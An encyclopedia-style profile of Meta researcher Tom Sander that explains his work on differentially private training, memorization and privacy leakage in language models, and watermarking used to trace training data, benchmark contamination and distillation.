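# Tom Sander: research career from differential privacy to watermarking at Meta FAIR

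## Education, doctorate and post at Meta

Tom Sander is a research scientist at Meta in Paris. He first worked on training machine learning models without exposing the data they learned from, and since 2024 he has worked mostly on watermarking, which means hiding a detectable signal in content. He is known for showing that such a signal can survive training. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) trained a language model partly on watermarked text and then found a statistical trace of that text in the model. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, gave the paper a spotlight. An earlier paper, TAN, reduced the compute needed to tune private training. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) introduced a watermark for AI-written text that is now part of Meta Seal, the company's official tools for tracing where media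 came from.

Sander's work on both differential privacy and watermarking starts from the fact that a trained model can keep traces of individual examples. These traces can reveal information about a patient whose record was in the training set, but they can also give a company evidence that a competitor trained on its model's answers. Sander's early papers try to make the influence of any one example too small to notice, while the later ones deliberately strengthen a trace so that someone who knows what to look for can find it.

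### Differential privacy, watermarks and p-values

Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one training example can change what a training procedure outputs. Private training adds random noise, so the limit applies to the probabilities of different outputs. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records but leaves out one patient's, and in 10% of training runs an outsider who studied the finished model would conclude that she has diabetes. A strict guarantee might cap that figure at about 11% with her record included. The outsider can still learn a good deal about diabetes in general, but very little from her record. Models trained without differential privacy have no such proven limit. According to the abstract of the talk *Tracing Data through Learning with Watermarking*, how private they are remains an open question, and researchers study it with membership inference,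 which estimates whether a given example was in the training set.

A watermark is a hidden signal in text, images or other media that a matching detector can find. In their slides for the 2024 paper, Sander and colleagues illustrate it with the "green list" scheme of John Kirchenbauer and co-authors. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the scheme uses a secret number (the key) and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into a green part and a red part, then makes the model more likely to choose a green token. The result reads as ordinary prose, but a detector with the key can redo every split and count the green tokens. In the slides' example, an unmarked text has 44 green tokens out of 91, and a watermarked one has 73 out of 99.

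The p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if the text has no watermark. An unmarked text should land on green about half the time, like a fair coin, so 73 or more greens out of 99 would occur by chance in about one in 800,000 unmarked texts. The unmarked text's 44 out of 91 has a p-value of roughly 0.66, which is no evidence of a watermark. A p-value is not the probability that a person wrote the text, because that also depends on how common watermarked texts are among those tested.

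Whoever runs a watermark detector must choose how small a p-value counts as a detection. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, use a threshold of one in a thousand. A university that checked 50,000 human-written essays at that threshold should expect about 50 false alarms. The same reasoning applies when testing whether a model was trained on watermarked data, where the p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the one observed if it was not.

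### Studies and first research

From 2016 to 2018, Sander attended the classes préparatoires at the Lycée Henri-IV in Paris, a two-year course of intensive mathematics and physics that prepares students for the entrance exams of the grandes écoles, France's selective higher schools. He then studied at École polytechnique, an engineering school in Palaiseau, outside Paris, from 2018 to 2022, specialising in applied mathematics and computer science. For his first-year service placement, he taught mathematics and helped the management at the University of Science and Technology of Hanoi. From September 2019 he also worked as an oral examiner in mathematics at Henri-IV.

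Before he worked on privacy, Sander spent a year on a team project with the supermarket chain Carrefour, forecasting short-term sales under the statistician Eric Moulines. By his account, the team beat the chain's own model, largely because it included outside events such as sports fixtures and protests. He also simulated very rare events under Emmanuel Gobet at École polytechnique, and spent the summer of 2020 at the bank BNP Paribas. He has described his work at the bank both as predicting customers' transactions and as fraud detection.

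From September 2020 to February 2021, Sander was a research assistant to François Yvon at LIMSI, a laboratory of the French national research centre CNRS. He worked on matching the vocabularies of different languages without a dictionary. Each word is represented as a point in space, and a technique called optimal transport looks for the way to move one language's points onto another's with the least total movement. Sander found that weighting each word by its frequency improved the matches for uncommon words.

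He moved to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, during an internship at Polytechnique Montréal from March to August 2021. Quentin Cappart and Louis-Martin Rousseau supervised his work on SeaPearl, a solver for constraint programming. Such a solver searches for a combination that obeys all the rules of a problem such as timetabling. The search can take very long if the solver tries options in a bad order, so SeaPearl uses reinforcement learning to pick a better one. École polytechnique gave Sander an award for the internship, one of ten for about two hundred students.

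Sander then completed the MVA (Mathématiques, Vision, Apprentissage) master's degree at École normale supérieure Paris-Saclay in 2021–2022, graduating with highest honours. The programme is a common route into machine learning research in France.

### The doctorate

Sander did his master's thesis at Meta's research laboratory in Paris from June to October 2022. It resulted in the TAN paper, which he wrote with Pierre Stock and Alexandre Sablayrolles. ICML, another leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper for 2023. Stock and Sablayrolles then became his first doctoral advisors at Meta.

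Sander did his doctorate at Meta and CMAP, the applied mathematics centre of École polytechnique, under a CIFRE agreement (Convention industrielle de formation par la recherche). In this French scheme, a company employs the doctoral student, usually for three years and with a state subsidy, while a university laboratory supervises the research. His papers from those years therefore list both affiliations.

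Sander now dates his doctorate from 2022 to 2026, but in an older CV he dated the CIFRE period from March 2023 to March 2026. That CV lists two papers as submitted to 2024 conferences, so he must have written it well before the doctorate ended, and the end date he gave was only planned. His employment as a doctoral student probably began in March 2023, which fits the usual three-year contract. The 2022 date may count from his internship, whose subject he continued in the doctorate.

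Sander's CV describes a doctorate in "privacy-preserving machine learning", and both of the doctoral papers it lists concern differential privacy. He and six co-authors released the final version of the second, on learning image representations privately from captions, in March 2024. His project then moved towards data tracing and watermarking. The radioactivity paper followed in April 2024, and Watermark Anything, which presents a watermark for parts of images, in November. He defended his thesis, "Data Tracing in Deep Learning for Privacy and Watermarking", at École polytechnique on 9 February 2026. He had joined Meta's research laboratory as a full-time employee on 1 September 2025.

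### Advisors and co-authors

Alain Durmus of École polytechnique and Chuan Guo of Meta advised the thesis in its final form. Durmus works on computational statistics, especially algorithms that draw random samples from complicated probability distributions. These algorithms are mathematically similar to training a network with added noise, so he was a natural supervisor for the privacy papers. He later co-authored the first watermarking papers. Guo studies privacy and security in machine learning and is the last author of the captioning paper.

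Of the two earlier advisors, Stock has worked on compressing neural networks as well as on private training. Sablayrolles's work is more relevant to the later half of Sander's research, which extends to text an idea Sablayrolles had already tried on images. In 2020, he and co-authors, including Matthijs Douze of Meta, published a way to mark images so that a classifier trained on them could be detected. They called the marked data "radioactive". The method could trace data that made up as little as 1% of a training set, according to the abstract of *Tracing Data through Learning with Watermarking*. The TextSeal paper, by Sander and colleagues, cites the 2020 work next to their own 2024 result.

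Pierre Fernandez, Sander's most frequent co-author on watermarking, also went through École polytechnique, the MVA and a doctorate at Meta, slightly earlier than Sander. Fernandez did his doctorate jointly with Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and defended it in January 2025. He writes that he started Meta's watermarking research during that doctorate. His methods cover images, video, audio and text, and he also advised on the European Union's code of practice for labelling AI-generated content. He lists mentoring a doctoral student whom the watermarking team later hired. He does not name the student, but Sander fits the description.

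The slides for the radioactivity paper list Sander and Fernandez as equal contributors and Douze, Durmus and Teddy Furon as "advisors", a label that refers to their roles on the paper. Of the three, only Durmus advised Sander's thesis. Furon and Douze, along with Hervé Jégou, had advised Fernandez's. Furon, at Inria in Rennes, specialises in watermarking and multimedia security. Douze works on similarity search, which is finding near-matches quickly in very large collections of images or other data.

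### Current post

Sander is a research scientist at FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), which is part of Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yann LeCun founded FAIR in 2013, according to Fortune (2025), and the laboratory does longer-term research, according to Huang in *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*. Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. *Meta restructures AI lab into four units, eyes potential job cuts* (Chang and Wang) reports that its head, Alexandr Wang, made FAIR one of its four groups in a memo that August.

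His 2026 papers mostly match that structure. The TextSeal paper, from May, and the October paper by Milis and colleagues both list his affiliation as FAIR, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), from later in October, lists only Meta Superintelligence Labs. All fourteen authors share that affiliation, and four of them were not on the first TextSeal paper, so the broader name may cover people from several groups and is weak evidence that Sander has left FAIR.

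Sander is on FAIR's watermarking team, which Fernandez says grew from zero to eight people in a year. He is first author and a corresponding author of TextSeal and TextSeal2, and he and Fernandez contributed equally to both. He is second author of the paper about public detectors, after Georgios Milis of the University of Maryland, who did the work as an intern at Meta.

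## Training models with differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and co-authors introduced differential privacy in 2006. Their definition compares two runs of the same training procedure, one on a dataset D and one on a dataset D′ with one example more or fewer. The procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set R of possible models,

$$P[M(D) \in R] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in R] + \delta.$$

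In the earlier hospital example, R is the set of models from which an outsider would conclude that the patient has diabetes. The privacy budget ε limits the factor by which one example can make that outcome more likely. δ is a small extra allowance, which Sander's papers set to one divided by the number of training examples. In the hospital example, a 10% chance can rise to at most about 11%, which corresponds to ε = 0.1 because e^0.1 is about 1.105.

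### DP-SGD and the price of large batches

Neural networks learn in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is a list of numbers showing how to change the model's parameters to reduce its error on that example. It then moves the parameters in the average direction. DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and co-authors published in 2016, changes this step as follows:

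1. Pick the batch at random, so that each of the N training examples enters it with probability q = B/N, where B is the average batch size.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately, and shrink any gradient longer than a fixed length C to length C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum. The setting σ is the noise multiplier.
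4. Divide by B and update the parameters.

In symbols, with θ for the parameters, ℓᵢ for the error on example i and γ for the step size, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\gamma}{B}\left[\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \mathrm{clip}_C\big(\nabla \ell_i(\theta)\big) + \mathcal{N}(0, C^2\sigma^2 I)\right].$$

After clipping, one example can shift the sum of gradients by at most C, and the noise hides shifts of that size. Each step still leaks a little information, so an accounting method adds up the leakage over all steps to get the final ε.

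Dividing by B also shrinks the noise, so the noise in the average gradient is proportional to σ/B. Lowering σ would reduce it, but ε grows very quickly once σ is small. Raising B increases ε much less, so researchers came to use enormous batches, which require a lot of computation. In 2022, Soham De and co-authors set the record for private training on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Reproducing their run took four days on 32 A100 GPUs, while training a good non-private model took a few hours on the same hardware. At four days per run, comparing twenty learning rates would have taken months.

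### TAN: tuning at small scale

Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2023), in *TAN Without a Burn*, found a way to do most of this tuning cheaply. TAN stands for "total amount of noise", and it combines the sampling rate q, the noise multiplier σ and the number of steps S. The paper defines it as 1/η, where

$$\eta^2 = \frac{q^2 S}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Here η measures how strongly one example stands out from the noise. Over S steps, an example enters about qS batches and adds at most C/B to the average each time, so it contributes at most about qSC/B in total. The noise grows more slowly because random errors partly cancel, and its total standard deviation is √S·σC/B. The ratio of the example's contribution to the noise is q√S/σ, which is η apart from a constant factor.

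When σ is above about 2, the privacy budget depends on η alone, apart from δ:

$$\varepsilon \approx \eta^2 + 2\eta\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

On ImageNet, η = 0.95 gives an ε of about 8. Doubling the batch size while cutting the number of steps to a quarter leaves η unchanged, so ε should barely move. Between two of the paper's full-size runs that differ in this way, ε went from 7.97 to 8.00. Below σ = 2, ε rises sharply, which the paper calls a "privacy wall". This threshold is an observed rule of thumb, so the authors still used standard accounting for the ε they reported.

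The small-scale runs keep the same ratio σ/B as the full-size ImageNet run, which had a batch size of 16,384, σ = 2.5 and 72,000 steps. Dividing both batch size and σ by 128 gives a batch of 128 and a σ of about 0.02. The noise in the average gradient stays the same, so training behaves similarly, but each step processes 128 times fewer images. A trial then takes less than a day on a single GPU. Accuracy is somewhat higher at small batch sizes and falls by a roughly constant amount each time the batch size doubles, so a straight line through the small-scale results can be extended to predict accuracy at full size.

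The best settings were the same at every batch size tested. Better settings raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points in the low-compute runs and by 5.9 points at full size, from 30.2% to 36.1%. More than half of the gain in the low-compute runs came from averaging each image's gradient over eight slightly altered copies. In a second low-compute search, bigger batches and fewer steps worked better, which brought the final result to 39.2% at ε = 8. That is 9 points above the paper's reproduction of the previous record, set by De and co-authors, and about 7 points above the 32.4% they had reported.

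The low-compute runs used to choose settings are not private. With σ at 0.02, the noise is only a fiftieth of what a single example can add to the sum, so it hides almost nothing. The ε of 8 covers only the final run, though strictly it should also account for the search, because the chosen settings depend on the data. Sander and his co-authors followed common practice in ignoring this, on the grounds that a few settings can carry very little information about any one example. They suggest tuning on a similar public dataset where one exists, and note that their method cannot be used where the rules forbid any non-private training on the data. Sander says on his website that TAN is used in production, but does not name the product.

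Even the improved model was far less accurate than non-private ones, which could already reach 88% on ImageNet. Its formal privacy guarantee was also weak. At ε = 8 the factor e^ε is about 3,000, so the definition would allow the 10% chance in the hospital example to rise to 99.97%. The case for such large budgets is mostly empirical. The definition assumes an attacker who sees every update during training, while a real one usually sees only the finished model. *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning* (Sander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which models trained at ε = 100 still resisted privacy attacks. But that work covers only attacks researchers have tried, while a small ε would also protect against attacks not yet invented.

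### Why small batches still do better

In the TAN experiments, accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 10 points as the batch size B grew from 128 to 16,384 with σ/B fixed. This was surprising because a larger batch then has the same added noise and a more accurate average gradient. The drop matters because good privacy requires large batches. Non-private training shows a similar pattern, but in DP-SGD clipping could also have been a cause.

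In *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD*, Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus (2024) removed the clipping from differentially private training and kept the noise. Small batches still gave better results than large ones, even when the added noise was larger than the gradients, so clipping cannot be the whole explanation. The paper attributes the effect to the randomness of the batches. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, some of which work better on new data, and the random variation between small batches steers training towards better ones. Researchers call this an implicit bias. Many had attributed it to the particular structure of that variation, which one might expect a large amount of unrelated noise to mask.

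The paper's proofs concern two much simpler models. The first is linear least squares, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the data. When there are more weights than examples, the proof bounds how far noisy training drifts, on average, from the path of ordinary training. Noisy training therefore ends near the same solution if the noise is modest and the steps are small.

The second is a diagonal linear network, a toy network that also computes a weighted sum but in which each weight is a difference of two squares, w₊² − w₋². Training it from smaller starting values leads to sparser solutions, in which most weights are close to zero. Earlier work had proved that the randomness of small batches acts like a smaller starting value. Sander and his co-authors proved that extra Gaussian noise shrinks this effective starting value further, but also shifts the solution by an amount that they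 bound. The proof does not show which effect is larger. In a simulation with 40 examples and 100 weights, of which only five should have been non-zero, training with the extra noise came closer to the correct weights than ordinary training did.

These theorems do not apply directly to DP-SGD because they leave out clipping and assume noise that fades as the error shrinks, which would make ε grow without limit. The ImageNet experiment is therefore stronger evidence about private training. It suggests that methods for improving non-private large-batch training could also help private training.

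### Learning from captions

More data also makes it easier to combine privacy with accuracy, since each example then has less influence on the model. In the TAN experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, doubling the training set from 25,000 to 50,000 images cut ε from 13.7 to 7.1 and raised accuracy from 71.1% to 74.0%. DP-Cap, the captioning paper's model, learned to caption images from a much larger set of 233 million image–caption pairs, drawn from the web dataset LAION-2B.

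Captions suit private training because they sum up what matters in an image in a few words, so the model can learn something useful from each example without absorbing much detail. The best earlier private method, ViP, trained a model to fill in missing parts of images, which also rewards learning irrelevant background. Captioning also gives each example its own gradient, which DP-SGD needs for clipping. Standard DP-SGD does not work with CLIP, a popular non-private method, because CLIP compares each image with the other captions in the batch.

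Unlike the ImageNet classifier, the captioning model DP-Cap learned equally well at every batch size tested when σ/B stayed fixed, so Sander and colleagues could use batches of 1.3 million. The noise in the average gradient was almost ten times smaller than in ViP. TAN's low-compute simulation worked especially well here, but its formula for ε did not apply because the run's σ of 0.728 was well below the threshold of 2. The formula would have given an ε of about 3.8, when the actual value was 8.

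A simple classifier trained on DP-Cap's internal representations of ImageNet photographs reached 65.8% with the largest version of the model, against 56.5% for ViP. These scores are not comparable with TAN's 39.2%, because the classifier used ImageNet's labels without any privacy and the guarantee covered only the LAION data. A mid-sized DP-Cap scored 63.4%, and the same model trained without privacy scored 77.5%. The gap was wider when the classifier had only ten labelled photographs per category: 57.9% without privacy, 31.8% at ε = 8 and 19.9% at ε = 1. On a test of choosing the correct caption over versions with the words reordered, privacy barely lowered the score (86.6% with privacy, 87.0% without).

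The public web images in this paper mainly stood in for a large private collection, such as a hospital's scans, to test whether private training could work at that scale. But public data can be sensitive too. Many developers train a model on web data without differential privacy and apply DP-SGD only when fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller dataset). *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) warns that this creates a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorized personal information from the web, and private fine-tuning does not erase it.

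### Private training in 2025 and 2026

Google's VaultGemma, released in 2025, is a language model with one billion parameters, pretrained entirely with DP-SGD. Its ε is at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so someone whose details appear in many sequences gets less protection. The team chose its settings with newer scaling laws, which, like TAN's, use small runs to predict large ones, and the predicted loss was within 1% of the actual loss. In a test on about a million training passages, the team detected memorization in every non-private Gemma model but none in VaultGemma. Private training still made the model much less capable. VaultGemma answered 11% of questions on a trivia benchmark, against 40% for the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size, and the team compares its overall performance to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

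Private fine-tuning takes much less compute. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies it to a model that completes programmers' code. But private fine-tuning can make a model less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles and checked the claims in new articles it wrote. On recent AI topics, 37.7% of claims were correct without privacy and 31.6% at ε = 8, which was no better than before fine-tuning. The noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones, so the model often states something false when it hasn't learned a fact.

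Another option is to change the training data. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, planted invented medication names in artificial patient records and tested whether fine-tuned models revealed them. DP-SGD at ε = 8 greatly reduced leakage but also made the models substantially less capable. Having another language model first rewrite the records, replacing unusual details with made-up ones, gave a better balance between privacy and ability. However, rewriting has no formal privacy guarantee, and the test used only about 7,000 records, which disadvantages DP-SGD because it works best with a lot of data.

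### Memorization and leakage

Researchers often check whether a model can continue a passage from its training data word for word, and assume that a model that memorizes more is less private. Sander, Jayaraman and colleagues tested this assumption in *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* (NeurIPS 2025). They fine-tuned language models on invented biographies containing personal details, trained the models to follow instructions, and then tried to extract the details in several ways.

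Models that were better at reciting the biographies did not necessarily reveal more in conversation. How well a model could use the information it had learned mattered more, and a smaller model that did this well could leak more than a larger one. Some kinds of personal detail were also easier to extract. A developer who tests only for recitation could therefore miss a model that reveals someone's address in response to a direct question. Zhao and colleagues cite this result and test the two kinds of leakage separately.

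Leakage can also increase after a model has finished learning the private data. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports that rewarding models for correct answers to harmless factual questions made it easier to extract email addresses they had memorized long before. This happened in three models of very different sizes, but only for addresses from the emails of the American company Enron. A model that passes a leakage test can therefore fail it after further training. Differential privacy avoids this problem because it limits what the model learns from each example, so the same ε still holds after any later training that does not reuse the private data.

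## Detecting what a model was trained on

Sander's work on tracing training data overlapped with his work on privacy. The radioactivity paper first appeared in February 2024, although his publication list dates it to April. His privacy papers on noisy training and on image captions came out within weeks of it. Sander and colleagues thank Sablayrolles, Stock and Guo, who all advised his doctorate at some point. The paper mentions differentially private training as one way a developer might weaken the trace that watermarked text leaves in a model.

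### From marked images to marked text

In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) designed special "radioactive" marks for images because ordinary image watermarks left no usable trace after training. They tested the marked images on three standard network designs. They detected the marks with p below 0.0001 when only 1% of the ImageNet training images carried them.

Ordinary text watermarks leave a detectable trace in models trained on the watermarked text. Sander and colleagues tested two existing schemes designed to identify AI-written text. A company that already watermarks its chatbot's answers can therefore also test whether someone trained a model on them, without changing the watermark.

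Most of their experiments used the green-list scheme, in which the key and the last k tokens, called the window, determine which fraction γ of the vocabulary forms the green list G. The language model gives every token v a raw score ℓ_v, and the watermark adds a bonus δ to the green ones before turning scores into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{\ell_v + \delta\,\mathbf{1}[v \in G]}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u + \delta\,\mathbf{1}[u \in G]}}.$$

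The main experiment used k = 2, γ = 1/4 and δ = 3. A bonus of 3 multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e³, or about 20. If the green tokens together had a 25% chance before the bonus, they have about an 87% chance after it. When the model is almost certain of the next token, as in the middle of a famous name, the bonus changes little.

If s of a text's N tokens are green, the p-value is the probability that a binomial variable with N trials and success rate γ is at least s. With these settings, about 100 tokens were enough for a p-value of 10⁻⁶.

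### How the trace gets into a model

A model trained on watermarked text learns many small, separate preferences rather than a general preference for green tokens, because each window has its own unrelated green list. For example, if the key makes "boat" green and "ship" red after "the small", the watermarked text will contain "the small boat" unusually often, and a model trained on it will become slightly more likely to continue "the small" with "boat". The split is different after "the large", and if that pair of words never came up in the watermarked text, the watermark does not affect the model's predictions there. An ordinary watermark detector therefore finds very little in the model's output.

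The paper's solution is to test the model on windows it probably saw in training. It calls the watermark's owner Alice and the developer she suspects Bob. If Alice can run Bob's model herself, she uses "reading mode". Without having the model write anything, she feeds it one of her watermarked texts, has it predict the next token at every position, and checks whether each prediction is green given the two tokens before it. The model therefore makes each prediction in a context like those in its training data.

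If Bob offers only a chatbot, Alice sends it prompts from her own model and scores the answers. She counts only tokens whose window also occurs in her watermarked texts. In one test, 75,000 scored tokens gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹² with this filter and 10⁻⁸ without it. She still needs much more text than in reading mode. The main chatbot tests scored 600,000 tokens from roughly 10,000 queries, compared with 225,000 in reading mode.

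How Alice tests Bob's model also depends on whether she knows which texts he may have used. If he queried her model from an identifiable account, she can test his model on the answers he received. Otherwise, she generates new, similar watermarked texts and relies on common windows appearing in both those texts and Bob's training data.

For the main experiment, Sander and his co-authors used Meta's Llama-2-chat to generate 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. They then fine-tuned Llama-1 on mixtures with different shares of watermarked text. Both models had 7 billion parameters. The watermark had no significant effect on the fine-tuned model's benchmark scores, so Bob would have no obvious sign of it.

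| Alice's access to Bob's model | She knows which texts he may have used | She does not know |
|---|---|---|
| She can run it | p < 10⁻³⁰ with 1% watermarked | p < 10⁻⁵ with 5% watermarked |
| She sees only its answers | p < 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% watermarked | p ≈ 10⁻⁵ with 10% watermarked |

Without a watermark, membership inference worked only in the easiest case, where Alice can run Bob's model and knows the texts. With a watermark, partial knowledge of Bob's training set helps a great deal. When 5% of his data was watermarked, the reading-mode p-value was about 10⁻⁶ if one in a thousand of Alice's test texts came from that set, and 10⁻¹⁶ if one in twenty did.

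The 5% figure applies only to this experiment, as the paper acknowledges. In general, the more closely a model fits its training data, the stronger the trace. When all the training data was watermarked, 10,000 scored predictions gave a p-value of about 10⁻³² after ordinary fine-tuning but only 10⁻¹¹ after Q-LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Longer windows weaken the trace because they recur less often. In a chatbot test on 30,000 tokens, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a one-token window and 0.04 with a four-token one.

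Bob can also try to remove the trace by fine-tuning the contaminated model again on text written by people. When the researchers did this, the p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. They did not test rephrasing the watermarked text before training. Each p-value also averages the exponents from several tests on the same trained model, so the experiments do not show how much the result would vary if Bob trained again.

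### Removing duplicates

The binomial formula treats each scored token as an independent draw with probability γ of being green. Repetition breaks this assumption. If Bob's model writes the same three tokens 500 times, the third token is green either every time or never, so the 500 results amount to a single draw. Watermark detectors commonly avoid counting repeats by scoring each combination of window and token only once.

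Testing a model creates a second problem because Alice's prompts are watermarked and language models often copy from their prompts. A model that repeats one of her phrases will produce green tokens even if it never trained on her text. Sander and colleagues therefore also skip any token whose window has already appeared in the prompt or, in reading mode, earlier in the text.

They checked both rules on models with no watermarked training data, where p-values should average 0.5. With only the first rule, the average in the chatbot test was below 10⁻³⁰, so Alice would almost certainly have accused an innocent developer. With both rules, the average was 0.42 in the chatbot test and 0.46 in reading mode.

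### Detecting contaminated benchmarks

Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions. Most are public, so the questions can end up in training data and inflate a model's score. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues proposed that benchmark makers watermark their questions before publishing them. A language model rewrites each question with a green-list watermark, using a separate key for each benchmark. Anyone with the key can then test a new model in reading mode, or the model's developer can run the test without releasing the model.

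One question about what determines an object's acceleration became "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?" In this version, 73% of the tokens were green, compared with 47% when the same model rephrased the question without a watermark. Existing models scored about the same on the original and watermarked versions of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and ranked in the same order. Elsewhere, some questions lost their meaning when rewritten, especially in mathematics, and one small model's score on part of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, rose from 38% to 42%. The score also rose when the questions were rephrased without a watermark, so the rewriting was probably the cause.

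To measure detection, the researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens. The watermarked questions and answers came from ARC-Easy, the harder ARC-Challenge and 5,000 MMLU questions, and the researchers inserted the full set a chosen number of times during training. They then asked the questions in a different format from the one used in training and measured how much accuracy had risen.

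| Exposures | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.13 |
| 4 | +4.3 points, p = 10⁻³ | +3.1 points, p = 0.06 | +5.1 points, p = 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | +9.5 points, p = 3 × 10⁻⁶ | +9.9 points, p = 3 × 10⁻⁵ | +10.2 points, p < 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | +18.2 points, p < 10⁻¹² | +24.9 points, p < 10⁻¹² | +23.5 points, p < 10⁻¹² |

The test detected leaked questions whenever they raised a model's score by more than about four points, but missed the leak on ARC-Challenge, where the gain was three points. ARC-Challenge has only 64,000 tokens, compared with 325,000 for the MMLU subset, so the test had less text to score. Smaller models had to see the questions more often to gain the same number of points, but for a given gain, the p-values were similar across model sizes. The p-value is therefore a better indicator of how much the leak helped a model than of how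 often the model saw the questions.

The trace in each prediction is tiny. After 16 exposures to ARC-Easy, 53% of the model's predictions were green, against 50% expected by chance. With only 100 predictions, an uncontaminated model would produce at least that many green ones about 31% of the time. But the test scored about 47,000 predictions, and about 24,900 were green. Chance would give 23,500, with a standard deviation of about 108, so the result is 13 standard deviations above chance, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻³⁹.

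This also explains why longer windows helped here, although they had weakened the trace in the 2024 experiments. A benchmark is short, and the rule against duplicates removes more of it when windows are short. With one-token windows, the share of green predictions was also 53%, but only 28,000 predictions were left to score, and the p-value was about 10⁻²⁶.

Sander and colleagues describe the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that a model is uncontaminated, but a p-value does not measure that. The difference hardly matters when the p-value is 10⁻³⁹, but it could matter at 10⁻³ for someone who screens hundreds of models.

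### A rival test

In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) also rewrite benchmark questions with a watermark. They make several versions of each question with different keys, publish one and keep the rest private. They then measure how predictable each version is to a suspect model, rather than counting green tokens. No version should be consistently more predictable to a model that has not seen the benchmark, while the published wording should be more predictable to one trained on it. The different keys make the versions differ, and the watermark also makes the wording slightly less predictable, which helps a model memorize it.

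STAMP needs much less exposure to the test questions. Rastogi and his co-authors continued training an existing 1-billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens that contained each question only once. STAMP's p-values were below 10⁻³ on all four benchmarks they tried. They also ran Sander's test, with a watermark bonus of δ = 2, on models trained on each question four times. It did not detect the questions, with p-values of 0.61 on ARC-Challenge and 0.13 on MMLU, while STAMP's were too small to report.

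Rastogi and colleagues conclude that Sander's method needs stronger watermarks and about 16 repetitions. They are right about the watermarks, since the results in the table above used δ = 4, but 16 repetitions is too high. At that strength, four exposures were enough on ARC-Easy and MMLU, and eight were enough on all three benchmarks. STAMP's experiments also used only 1,000 questions per benchmark, which puts Sander's test at a disadvantage because it depends on the number of scored tokens. STAMP still seems clearly more sensitive when a benchmark leaks only once or twice.

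Rastogi and his co-authors also object that Sander's test requires the rewriting model and the suspect model to share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because the test looks up green lists by token. Sander and his colleagues used the same tokenizer throughout and acknowledge this as a limitation. They suggest scoring only the tokens that both vocabularies contain, which would leave fewer tokens and a weaker test, but they did not try it. STAMP avoids the problem by comparing whole passages, but it needs the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, which many commercial chatbots do not provide.

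Neither method can help with a benchmark that is already public. Sander and his co-authors also say that theirs is mainly for accidental contamination. A developer who wanted to cheat could rephrase the questions, or train the model only to produce the answers, not to predict the questions. The second would bypass the test entirely, because the watermark is in the questions. Watermarking the answers might help, but they are often too short.

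### Detecting distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It can transfer much of an expensive model's ability at low cost, and some developers forbid customers from doing this to their models. In the TextSeal paper, Sander and colleagues tested whether watermarks survive distillation when the training data is long written-out reasoning. They compared TextSeal with Gumbel-Max, the older watermark it builds on, and SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini.

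The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the student was Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The teacher wrote solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems that the student could not solve. After the researchers removed wrong, unfinished and repetitive solutions, 2,352 solutions with the TextSeal watermark remained. Training on them raised the student's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 64.5% to 79.9%. A student trained on unwatermarked solutions reached 75.5%.

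The researchers then ran the reading-mode test on the same solutions the student had trained on, scoring between 1.4 and 2.2 million tokens for each watermark. The main results table gives p-values of about 10⁻³⁶ for TextSeal, 10⁻²⁵ for Gumbel-Max and 10⁻¹⁴ for SynthID. Part of TextSeal's lead came from having more training data than Gumbel-Max, which lost more solutions to repetition. When both had the same amount of data, Gumbel-Max left the stronger trace.

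A separate comparison of scoring formulas in the paper gives TextSeal a different p-value, 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰, with what seems to be the same formula and data. The paper does not explain the difference, but both p-values are too small for chance to be a plausible explanation. More importantly, the table gives no p-value for the student trained on unwatermarked solutions. The 2024 paper included that kind of check, which is how the researchers discovered that copying from prompts could cause false alarms.

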